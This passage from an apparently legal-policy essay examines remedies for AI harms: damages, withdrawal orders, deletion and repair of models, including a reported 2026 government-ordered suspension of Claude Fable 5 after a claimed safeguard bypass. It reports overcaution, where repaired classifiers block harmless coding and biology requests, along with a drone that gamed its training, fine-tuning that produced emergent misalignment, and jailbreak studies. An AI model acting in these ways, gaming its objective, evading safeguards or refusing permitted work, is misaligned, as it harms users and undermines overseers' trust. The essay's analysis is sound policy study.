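They illustrate this with a red light. Most people think they shouldn't drive through it, whatever the fine, but others treat the fine as a price. An engineer programming a car faces the same choice. He can write an absolute rule against entering the junction, which works like an injunction, or give the act a negative weight that the car balances against its other goals, which works like damages. A car with an absolute rule would obey it even with a truck about to hit it from behind, so the rule is less safe than it looks. The engineer has to specify the exceptions that people understand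 without being told.

So the law has to act through the companies behind the machine, and damages may not give any of them an incentive to prevent the next harm. In the study-help app, the developer and the deployer may each expect the other to pay for an injury. If both are wrong, neither makes the repair.

A company that properly weighs lives against costs runs a different risk. To decide how careful a car should be, it has to write down what a life is worth, and the victims' lawyers may later show that document to a jury. Juries have punished companies for this kind of calculation. If a jury adds punitive damages for it, the award no longer matches the harm, and other companies learn not to put their reasoning in writing.

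Lemley and Casey are nearly as worried about orders that tell a machine what to do as they are about damages. They describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that the quickest way to the centre was to leave the circle. If engineers can make this mistake with their own machine, a judge can too, and the machine will follow a badly worded order without the common sense a person would use.

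The argument fits some AI systems better than others. A self-driving car may well have a component that weighs possible outcomes, where an engineer could enter the cost of a collision. A chatbot built on a language model has no obvious place to enter a cost for encouraging self-harm. Its developer has to train the behaviour out or block it from outside, then test whether the change worked. So for chatbots, the penalty has to influence the developer's decisions about training and release.

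### The case for money alone

The best argument for awarding only damages is that courts know less than developers about how models work. To award compensation, a judge needs to know what the victim has lost. To write a good order, the judge also needs to know why the model failed, which repairs would work, and what else they would break. Lemley and Casey give the example of algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. A judge might order the designer to ignore gender to make the algorithm fairer. Because men reoffend more often than women, the algorithm would then overstate the risk that women pose, and more of them may stay in jail.

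Orders can also stop useful products. Lemley and Casey think courts are more likely to stop a new system than an established one, even if the established one is worse, because it has a longer record. A flawed algorithm for directing police patrols might still be better than the instincts of officers, some of whom are prejudiced. Damages let the company keep a valuable product running while it looks for the cheapest repair. Damages also influence developers that nobody has sued, while an order normally binds only the company in court.

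Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with safety rules set by an authority. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. The comparison carries over fairly well to court orders.

The chatbot's developer has the conversation logs and test results, while the court sees only what the parties show it. This difference in knowledge favours damages. But many victims won't sue, because they don't know that the chatbot contributed to their injury or can't prove it. Developers differ in their ability to pay. Neither remedy clearly costs less to administer, since damages may require a separate case for every victim, while an order needs one case and then years of checking.

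In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both systems is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and injurers don't always pay for all the harm they cause. The court's limited knowledge is therefore a better reason to write orders carefully than to rely on damages when nine in ten victims recover nothing. A judge could specify the result, leave the method to the developer, and allow enough time to test the repair, as Lemley and Casey recommend.

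### What liability law offers in December 2026

The EU is about to make it easier for victims to recover damages. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. If a state is late, a victim generally can't rely on the new directive against a private company.

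Under the new rules, software counts as a product, including AI systems. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Several provisions should raise p:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.
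- The company can't exclude its liability by contract.

Other provisions affect H. Under the new directive, injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The 1985 directive let member states set a cap of €70 million or more on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The new one removes that option, which matters when a model gives the same bad answer to thousands of people.

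The directive also comes close to creating a duty to repair. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. But the directive still gives the victim a right only to compensation, not to the update.

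It also has gaps, since discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability on their own. The recitals also state that information is not a product, so a chatbot's developer might argue that harmful words are information and not a software defect. Courts have yet to settle this.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who have to prove fault, by giving them access to evidence and a presumption that the fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those victims still depend on national rules of proof.

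The best-known chatbot claims in the United States have ended in settlements. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her son became emotionally attached to one and died by suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her suit and several others on undisclosed terms. By then, Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

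Expected liability may have led the company to change its product without an order. But the company also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. The settlements give other victims little to use in their own cases, because no court decided whether the chatbot was defective. A developer estimating its own liability also can't see what the defendants paid.

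### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

Garcia's lawsuit is one of the incidents in *What Comes After Harm?*, which gives the broadest picture of what companies and others do after AI causes harm. The researchers took all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI incidents. They studied 200 in detail to develop a list of possible responses, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for those responses in all 1,060.

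| Response | Incidents | Who mostly acted |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | AI companies (489) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, ban or other penalty | 114 | Regulators and government bodies (101) |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | AI companies (109) |
| Compensation | 65 | AI companies (53) |
| Permanent or long-term discontinuation | 47 | AI companies (39) |

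Compensation followed in about 6% of incidents. The sums varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over autocomplete suggestions that damaged his reputation, while a background-check company and its subsidiary paid $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports. Affected users sued in 84 incidents, but few of the legal actions in the collection had ended when the study was done.

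The 6% isn't an estimate of p because it counts incidents, not victims, and some incidents may have caused no loss that a court would compensate. The repository relies mainly on public sources such as news reports, so it misses settlements and repairs that companies never announced. The language model matched human judgments about the responses 87% of the time, and a 13% error rate is large for something as rare as compensation. The low figure is consistent with most victims recovering nothing, but it can't show how many recover nothing.

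The study also doesn't test whether damages lead to repairs, since it doesn't report whether companies that paid compensation were more likely to redesign their systems than companies that didn't. The researchers did find that companies typically made design changes at their own discretion and without outside oversight, and that the people affected had almost no part in them.

The researchers expect some of the harms to recur. A removal or recall usually deals with one source of harm and leaves the rest of the system in place. For example, companies removed images of Australian children from a training dataset after it emerged that the images had been collected without consent. The same kind of harm can appear elsewhere if nobody corrects the underlying design or the lack of oversight. Discontinuing a product goes further, but the company doesn't have to explain the decision or stick to it,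 and it may later bring back a similar feature.

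## Orders to withdraw a model

A court or regulator can order a withdrawal before anyone knows why a model failed or how to repair it. While the chatbot is switched off, it can't encourage anyone else to hurt themselves. But several million people lose it at once, so much of the work of drafting a withdrawal order is narrowing it.

### Narrowing the order

The judge in the chatbot case could leave the model in use and withdraw only the feature that made the harm possible. The man came to harm hours into a conversation, after two months of earlier ones, so the order might limit the length of conversations or stop the app from using earlier chats. Most users would barely notice a limit on length. But the judge has to guess the cause correctly. If the earlier chats caused the harm, a limit on length won't protect the next user. A limit in the developer's own app also wouldn't protect people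 using the study-help app.

An order can also cover only some users, such as minors or people in crisis. Its effect then depends on how well the developer can identify those users. The developer's app has an age check, but through the API the developer receives text and may know nothing about the student who typed it. A classifier can look for signs of crisis but may miss some. A developer that can't identify the users an order covers must either risk breaking the order or withdraw the model from everyone.

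Location is easier to check, because a company can usually see roughly where a connection comes from, and a user needs some effort to disguise it. The harder problem is legal. Perez contrasts two cases about search results. In *Equustek*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove results worldwide, while in *Google v. CNIL* the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal. A purely national order would protect the man and his neighbours, but the model would keep answering people abroad.

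Finally, the judge has to decide when the withdrawal ends. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, agreed in 2024 to a five-year ban on using facial recognition in its shops. A fixed period makes sense when the problem is how a company uses a technology. It suits the chatbot less well, because the developer will probably have replaced the model long before five years are up, and the ban would end whether or not the replacement was any safer. The judge could instead order the chatbot to stay offline until it no longer encourages self-harm in long conversations. The judge would have to include that condition in the order from the start, or the developer couldn't know what to fix.

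### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented withdrawal of a leading AI model began on June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

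On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, mostly from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. According to a source at the company, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

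The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either version, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US citizens could have kept their access, but the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So it switched off both versions for everyone.

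Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to actual harm. Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

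Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts a quite different version from the government's side, given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or pull the model. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and sided with Anthropic. She thought the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would normally ask.

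Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, users could still freely get the behaviour in the report from other models after the withdrawal.

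Access came back in steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, while Fable stayed offline. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

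Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The app passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again on July 1, after 19 days.

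### An export control used as an off switch

Lutnick's stated concern behind the June order was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, as the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. The order was not a remedy for harm, since there was no injured claimant and no court had found Anthropic liable.

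Even as an export control, the order had an uncertain legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but criticised the letter for setting no standard. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

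A judge considering an order to withdraw the chatbot can still learn from the episode that a developer is able to switch off a hosted model worldwide. Anthropic did so less than five hours after the letter arrived. The withdrawal also affected customers who used Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order against the chatbot's developer could therefore cut off the study-help app too, even if the app's company was not part of the lawsuit.

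The Commerce Department acted much faster than the courts in the Kenyan case against Meta, which has taken years, but partly because it skipped the steps that take courts so long. No judge examined the evidence first, and after the model was withdrawn, the two sides were still arguing about what the bypass could do. That process might be acceptable for a short interim order against a chatbot that seems to be encouraging users to hurt themselves, where a few days' delay could lead to a death, but it is a poor basis for a permanent order.

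Two features of the order would be worth avoiding. First, it applied to only some users, but Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so the model was withdrawn from everyone. A judge who barred only minors from the chatbot, with immediate effect, could get the same result if the developer didn't trust its age check enough to risk contempt. A few weeks' notice might keep such an order narrow. Second, the order ran "until further notice" instead of until Anthropic met a stated standard. The company and the officials had to negotiate the terms of the model's return, and Anthropic made promises about future models that went well beyond fixing one bypass.

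### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Withdrawals like this are rare in the public record. Perez looked for them in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

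In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after racist posts (2016) |
| An order by an agency | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars (2021) |
| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro (2022) |
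| A cut-off by an infrastructure provider | 34 | |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | |

Agencies and courts account for 99 stops, or about 8% of the incidents. These stops include the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and only 13 on private claims like the one the man in the chatbot case would bring.

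The two models agreed on whether to keep an incident in 91% of cases, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coder who always answered "no stop" would also be right about four times in five. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for that decision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez warns that kappa understates agreement when one answer dominates. Perez resolved the disagreements under a fixed procedure and rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, changing five.

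The 80% also reflects Perez's strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawals made after a completed harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and some bruising. The mall took its robots out of service within days. A guarantee of non-repetition is supposed to achieve exactly this, yet the incident counts as "no stop". This rule is hard to apply consistently, as Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

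So the study undercounts withdrawals that protect people from further harm, and it can't show how many it misses. *What Comes After Harm?* did count the steps companies took after an incident, and withdrawals were uncommon there too. But both databases contain only reported incidents, so they are unlikely to include a system that its owner quietly switched off before it hurt anyone.

Perez also examined what was missing when nobody stopped a system. In 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible in principle but would have needed legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) that didn't exist. This split is the least reliable part of the study because it has no agreement figure of its own and depends heavily on Perez's choice to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

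The pattern reverses for physical harm, where the technology to interrupt it was missing in 51 of 64 cases. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of the harm was self-harm or resulted from medical advice. Perez is concerned with interrupting a harm in progress, which for the man in the invented case would have meant recognising the danger in the middle of a conversation. The developer needs no new technology to take the chatbot offline the next morning, so these figures don't show that the chatbot would be technically hard to withdraw.

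### Copies, derived models and successors

Anthropic could switch off Fable because people reached it only through services that Anthropic and its partners ran. Microsoft had less control over WizardLM 2, an open-weight model it published on Hugging Face in April 2024. Microsoft soon deleted the model because it had not tested it for toxic output, but people had already downloaded and reshared it (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024, *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*). Microsoft also had no legal way to recall the copies, because it had used an open-source licence that it couldn't revoke.

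Gagnon and colleagues propose a licence that would let a developer require everyone to move to a newer version, forbid particular uses, or end permission to use the model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply, which is 30 days in the paper's example. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. If the chatbot's developer had released the weights under such a licence, a court could order it to revoke permission, which an ordinary open-source licence would not let it do.

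However, revoking the licence would only make further use unlawful. A company with a legal department would probably stop, but an anonymous user might not. Gagnon and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that licence files alone would bring every downstream copy into compliance.

An order to stop distributing a model can still be worth making when copies survive. In *PJS v. News Group Newspapers*, a privacy case that Perez discusses, the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction in place although the story had already appeared abroad and online, because further publication could cause more distress. How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on who causes the harm. Few people in a crisis will download a large model and find the hardware to run it, so closing the app and the download page would protect most of them. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack may well do so, and needs only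 one surviving copy.

People also turn copies into new models by fine-tuning the weights or by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. A download site can search for files identical to the withdrawn one, but that search will miss a fine-tuned version because it is a different file. Perez notes that further training can make it hard to recognise where a model came from. This is also a problem for orders to delete a model.

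An order can also miss the developer's other models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so an order that named only Fable would have left Mythos running. Suppose the chatbot's developer briefly fine-tunes version 1 and releases the result as version 2 a month after the judgment. An order against "version 1" wouldn't cover it, while an order against "any successor" would also ban a version that fixes the problem. A better order would cover any model that uses the withdrawn weights or was developed from them, until the developer shows that the fault is fixed.

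### What users lose

People who depend on a model usually have no say in its withdrawal. When Fable was withdrawn, developers' automated work stopped mid-task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

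One customer, Legion, sued the government on June 23 and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is a US start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It had reason to describe its losses strongly because it was trying to get the order overturned, and it could have used Fable for three days at most. Its main complaint was that it would fall behind its competitors while the model was unavailable. Gartner, a consultancy, thought the immediate effect on organisations was limited because Fable had been live so briefly. Companies would find it much harder to give up a model they had built into their products over a year.

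Anthropic's customers could also fall back on its other models, which stayed online throughout. This made sense in cybersecurity, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous, but it might not for the chatbot. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about self-harm, the older model failed much more often than its successor. If a judge withdrew the chatbot's current model and the developer replaced it with an older one, users in crisis could be in more danger than before. The order should therefore also specify what may replace the model, or at least require the replacement to do no worse.

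Other users will go to a competitor. Axios reports that companies rushed to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) expected the order to increase demand for models that people can download and run themselves. Price already favoured the switch, since a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $50 from Fable and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Neither article measures how many customers left because of the order, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a popular platform for using different models. An article in Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust among AI users around the world, and that lifting the ban did not repair it.

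For a company, moving to a weaker model mainly means slower or poorer work. But a user of the chatbot who moves to a downloaded model with no classifier or helpline banner may be less safe, and neither the court nor the developer will find out.

A model can also return from withdrawal less useful, because its new safeguards block harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable's return, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. A repaired chatbot might similarly end any conversation that mentions sadness, even with people who only wanted to talk.

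Someone who talks to the chatbot every evening may depend on it in a way that a software company doesn't. Fable's users lost access on a Friday night with almost no warning, and doing the same to a person in crisis could be dangerous. A court could order the developer to withdraw the chatbot in stages. The developer would immediately stop it from handling conversations about self-harm and direct those users to human help, while the study-help company would have a few weeks to find another model. Each extra week exposes more people to the faulty model, so the delay should apply only to uses that don't carry the risk that injured the man. If the developer can't reliably separate those uses, the whole chatbot has to go offline at once, with a message telling users where else to get help.

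## Orders to delete, retrain or modify a model

After a withdrawal, the developer still has the faulty model and could bring it back unchanged. An authority can prevent that by ordering the developer to destroy or repair the model. US regulators began ordering companies to destroy models in 2019, usually because of how the companies had obtained their training data. The most useful precedents for repair orders involve cars.

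### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered model deletion in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through an app. The company had already filed for bankruptcy and did not oppose the FTC's request for judgment. The FTC issued its *Final Order* on November 25, 2019, and it took effect 60 days after the agency served it. The company then had ten days to delete the data and anything that came from it, "including any algorithms or equations". It had to confirm the deletion within 30 days in a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury. The order covered work that originated even partly in the data, so the company would have had to delete an algorithm even if it was also built on lawful data.

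The next case involved Everalbum, a working business that ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses.

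The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos from closed accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete face embeddings (sets of numbers that describe a face) made without users' express consent, and any model developed even partly with users' biometric data. Everalbum had to provide a sworn statement for each deletion. It could keep material it needed to preserve as evidence in a lawsuit, an exception that would also matter to other people injured by the chatbot.

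Everalbum had closed the app in September 2020, before the order became final, and later renamed itself Paravision. In its compliance report, Paravision told the FTC that it had confirmed all the deletions on time. It was still selling face recognition to businesses and governments. It said it had trained this technology on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from foreign suppliers who were required to obtain consent. The order took away the models built with misused photos but left the company in the same business. That is reasonable when the company's wrong was how it got its data, but it would not be enough if the technology itself were hurting people.

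From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed innocent customers, searched them, or called the police. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not regularly check it afterwards.

Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance under the settlement, which was announced in December 2023 and entered by a federal court in February 2024. It had 45 days to delete the photos and videos used in the system, according to the HIPAA Journal. It also had to delete any algorithms developed from them and direct third parties to do the same.

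Before using an automated biometric security system in future, Rite Aid must set up a programme to identify and address the risks to customers, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. If it can't control those risks, it must stop using the system. These requirements are closer to a guarantee of non-repetition than the deletion is, because they concern how a future system affects people.

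### The FTC's policy in 2025 and 2026

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica in which the FTC used model deletion. The agency has since become more reluctant. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. Meador added that all options were still available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

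That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid in a case similar to Everalbum's. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data. The settlement forbids OkCupid to misrepresent its privacy practices but does not require anyone to delete anything.

The recipient, Clarifai, deleted the material anyway. It had received the data in 2014 to train face recognition models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). In April 2026, after holding the photos for more than 11 years, the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on it.

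The FTC still makes companies delete data. A 2026 order gave an education technology provider 90 days to do so, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Kochava, which sells location data, agreed to delete sensitive location data it lacked confirmed consent to hold, or make it non-sensitive. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) notes that the Kochava order lasts 10 years, compared with 20 in similar settlements under the previous administration.

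The FTC has also cancelled an earlier AI order. In 2024 Rytr, an AI writing service, agreed to stop offering a tool for generating customer reviews. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December by two votes to none, reasoning that Rytr had not broken the law and so the restriction brought consumers no benefit (FTC, *Rytr Order*). Rytr never had to delete a model, but a developer ordered to delete one could now make a similar argument.

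The FTC can still seek model deletion, but its recent settlements suggest it will do so less often. DiResta finds that the agency still pursues false claims about AI products but does less about what the products can do. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue the chatbot's developer unless the developer had misled people about the chatbot's safety.

### Deletion for bad data and deletion for harmful use

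Lee argues that two different remedies share the name "algorithmic disgorgement". Data-based deletion responds to a wrong a company committed while making a model, usually unlawful data collection. It follows the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong. Use-based deletion responds to harm caused by using a model, even if the company built it lawfully. Like a product recall, it is meant to protect the public.

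In Lee's account, the Rite Aid order marked the shift towards use-based deletion, but it didn't necessarily cover the algorithms that had produced the false matches. It required the deletion of algorithms derived from images that Rite Aid had collected, but Rite Aid had obtained the system from outside suppliers. A supplier could have kept the original algorithm and sold it to another shop.

Lee objects to use-based deletion mainly because several companies usually contribute to one AI system, and one model may support many systems. Deletion can therefore miss the company at fault and hurt others. Suppose the study-help company had written a system prompt telling the model to agree with whatever students said, and a student was injured as a result. Deleting the model would punish its developer, but the study-help company could connect its app to another model and keep the prompt. Every other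 business using the deleted model would lose its product.

The first half of this argument doesn't help the developer in the original case, because it both built the model and ran the app that injured the man. The second half still applies, since deletion would disable the study-help app. Lee accepts that deletion can be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks that often won't be the case. Product recalls are a better pattern because they range from adding a warning label or making a small repair to halting production and giving refunds.

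If an order requires only deletion, the developer could delete the model, train another in the same way, and release a chatbot with the same fault.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy*, which Margot Kaminski reviews in Jotwell together with Lee's article, is mostly about data-based deletion. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because any unlawful data in the training set can lead to the deletion of the whole model. Under this rule, a company that trained a model on ten million photos and had obtained 1,000 of them unlawfully would also lose the value of the other 9,999,000.

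Wilf-Townsend would first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. One person's data contributes almost nothing to a leading language model, so deleting the whole model would take away far more than the wrongful gain. Deletion might still be right after weighing how blameworthy the company was, the hardship on each side, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering would do instead. Kaminski objects that an authority can order deletion without putting a price on a loss of privacy, and that valuing the contribution of particular data would bring back that pricing problem.

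Defenders of deletion care more about removing the incentive to break the law, because a company that expects to keep its model may treat a fine as the price of the data. The FTC had previously let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

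Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger argument that repairing a model would not undo copyright infringement, because the developer had already copied the works. They say this would be true even if the repaired model's answers were statistically identical to those of a model trained without the disputed works. They compare the repair to a thief returning stolen property. Their argument assumes that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which courts have not accepted in every case.

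Their argument may hold in copyright, but it supports the opposite conclusion for the chatbot, because the chatbot's answers injured the man. If a repaired model answered exactly like one that had never had the fault, it would be just as safe for the next user, whatever remained in its weights.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, address companies that train a new model on an old model's output. If a court has found that the old model's training infringed copyright, they propose a presumption that models mainly derived from it are tainted too. The developer could rebut this by proving that the new model had an independent and lawful origin, or by showing verifiable unlearning or a rebuild. A company could then not avoid the consequences of the ruling just by training a successor on the old model's output and deleting the old model.

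### Six ways to repair a model

If the judge orders a repair instead, the developer has six main options. The times and costs below are rough estimates for a large model and leave out testing.

| Repair | Time | Cost | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Almost nothing | Everything |
| Safety classifier | Days to weeks | Development, plus computing for every message | Everything |
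| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Hundreds of dollars to millions | Most of what the model learned before |
| Machine unlearning | Days to weeks | Similar to fine-tuning | Often much of the "forgotten" knowledge |
| Retraining from an earlier version | Weeks to months | Part of the original training cost | Everything learned up to that version |
| Retraining from scratch | Months | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | Nothing from the old model |

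The developer could add a line to the system prompt instructing the model never to encourage self-harm. Such changes can have large effects. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed instructions that were separate from the underlying model and had been live for about 16 hours, and removed them.

A model may stop following its prompt in a long conversation, which is when the man came to harm. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues found that chatbots drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A prompt in the developer's app also wouldn't apply to the study-help app.

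To build a **safety classifier**, the developer collects or generates examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, trains a smaller model to tell them apart, and decides how confident the classifier must be before it intervenes. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

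A small increase in refusals affects many people when a product is popular. With five million conversations a day, 0.38% would mean 19,000 extra interruptions. The figures also come from requests for dangerous technical knowledge, such as help with chemical weapons. A person in crisis may never make an obviously dangerous request, so the classifier would have to judge a whole conversation. The classifier that ended the Fable withdrawal targeted one known bypass, which is an easier task.

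To fine-tune a model, the developer gathers conversations in which it failed, writes better answers or has people rate several, and trains the model to prefer the good ones. This changes the model's tendencies, so the study-help app would also get the repair once its company used the new version.

Fine-tuning can have side effects unrelated to its purpose. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI researchers later found that around 120 good examples were enough to reverse the effect in a similar model. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore repair bad behaviour, but later fine-tuning for another purpose could damage the repair, so an order should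 also cover later updates.

**Machine unlearning.** In a common version, engineers train the model to do badly on material it should forget while training it to keep its performance on everything else. Standard tests may then suggest that the knowledge has gone. Other researchers have repeatedly recovered it:

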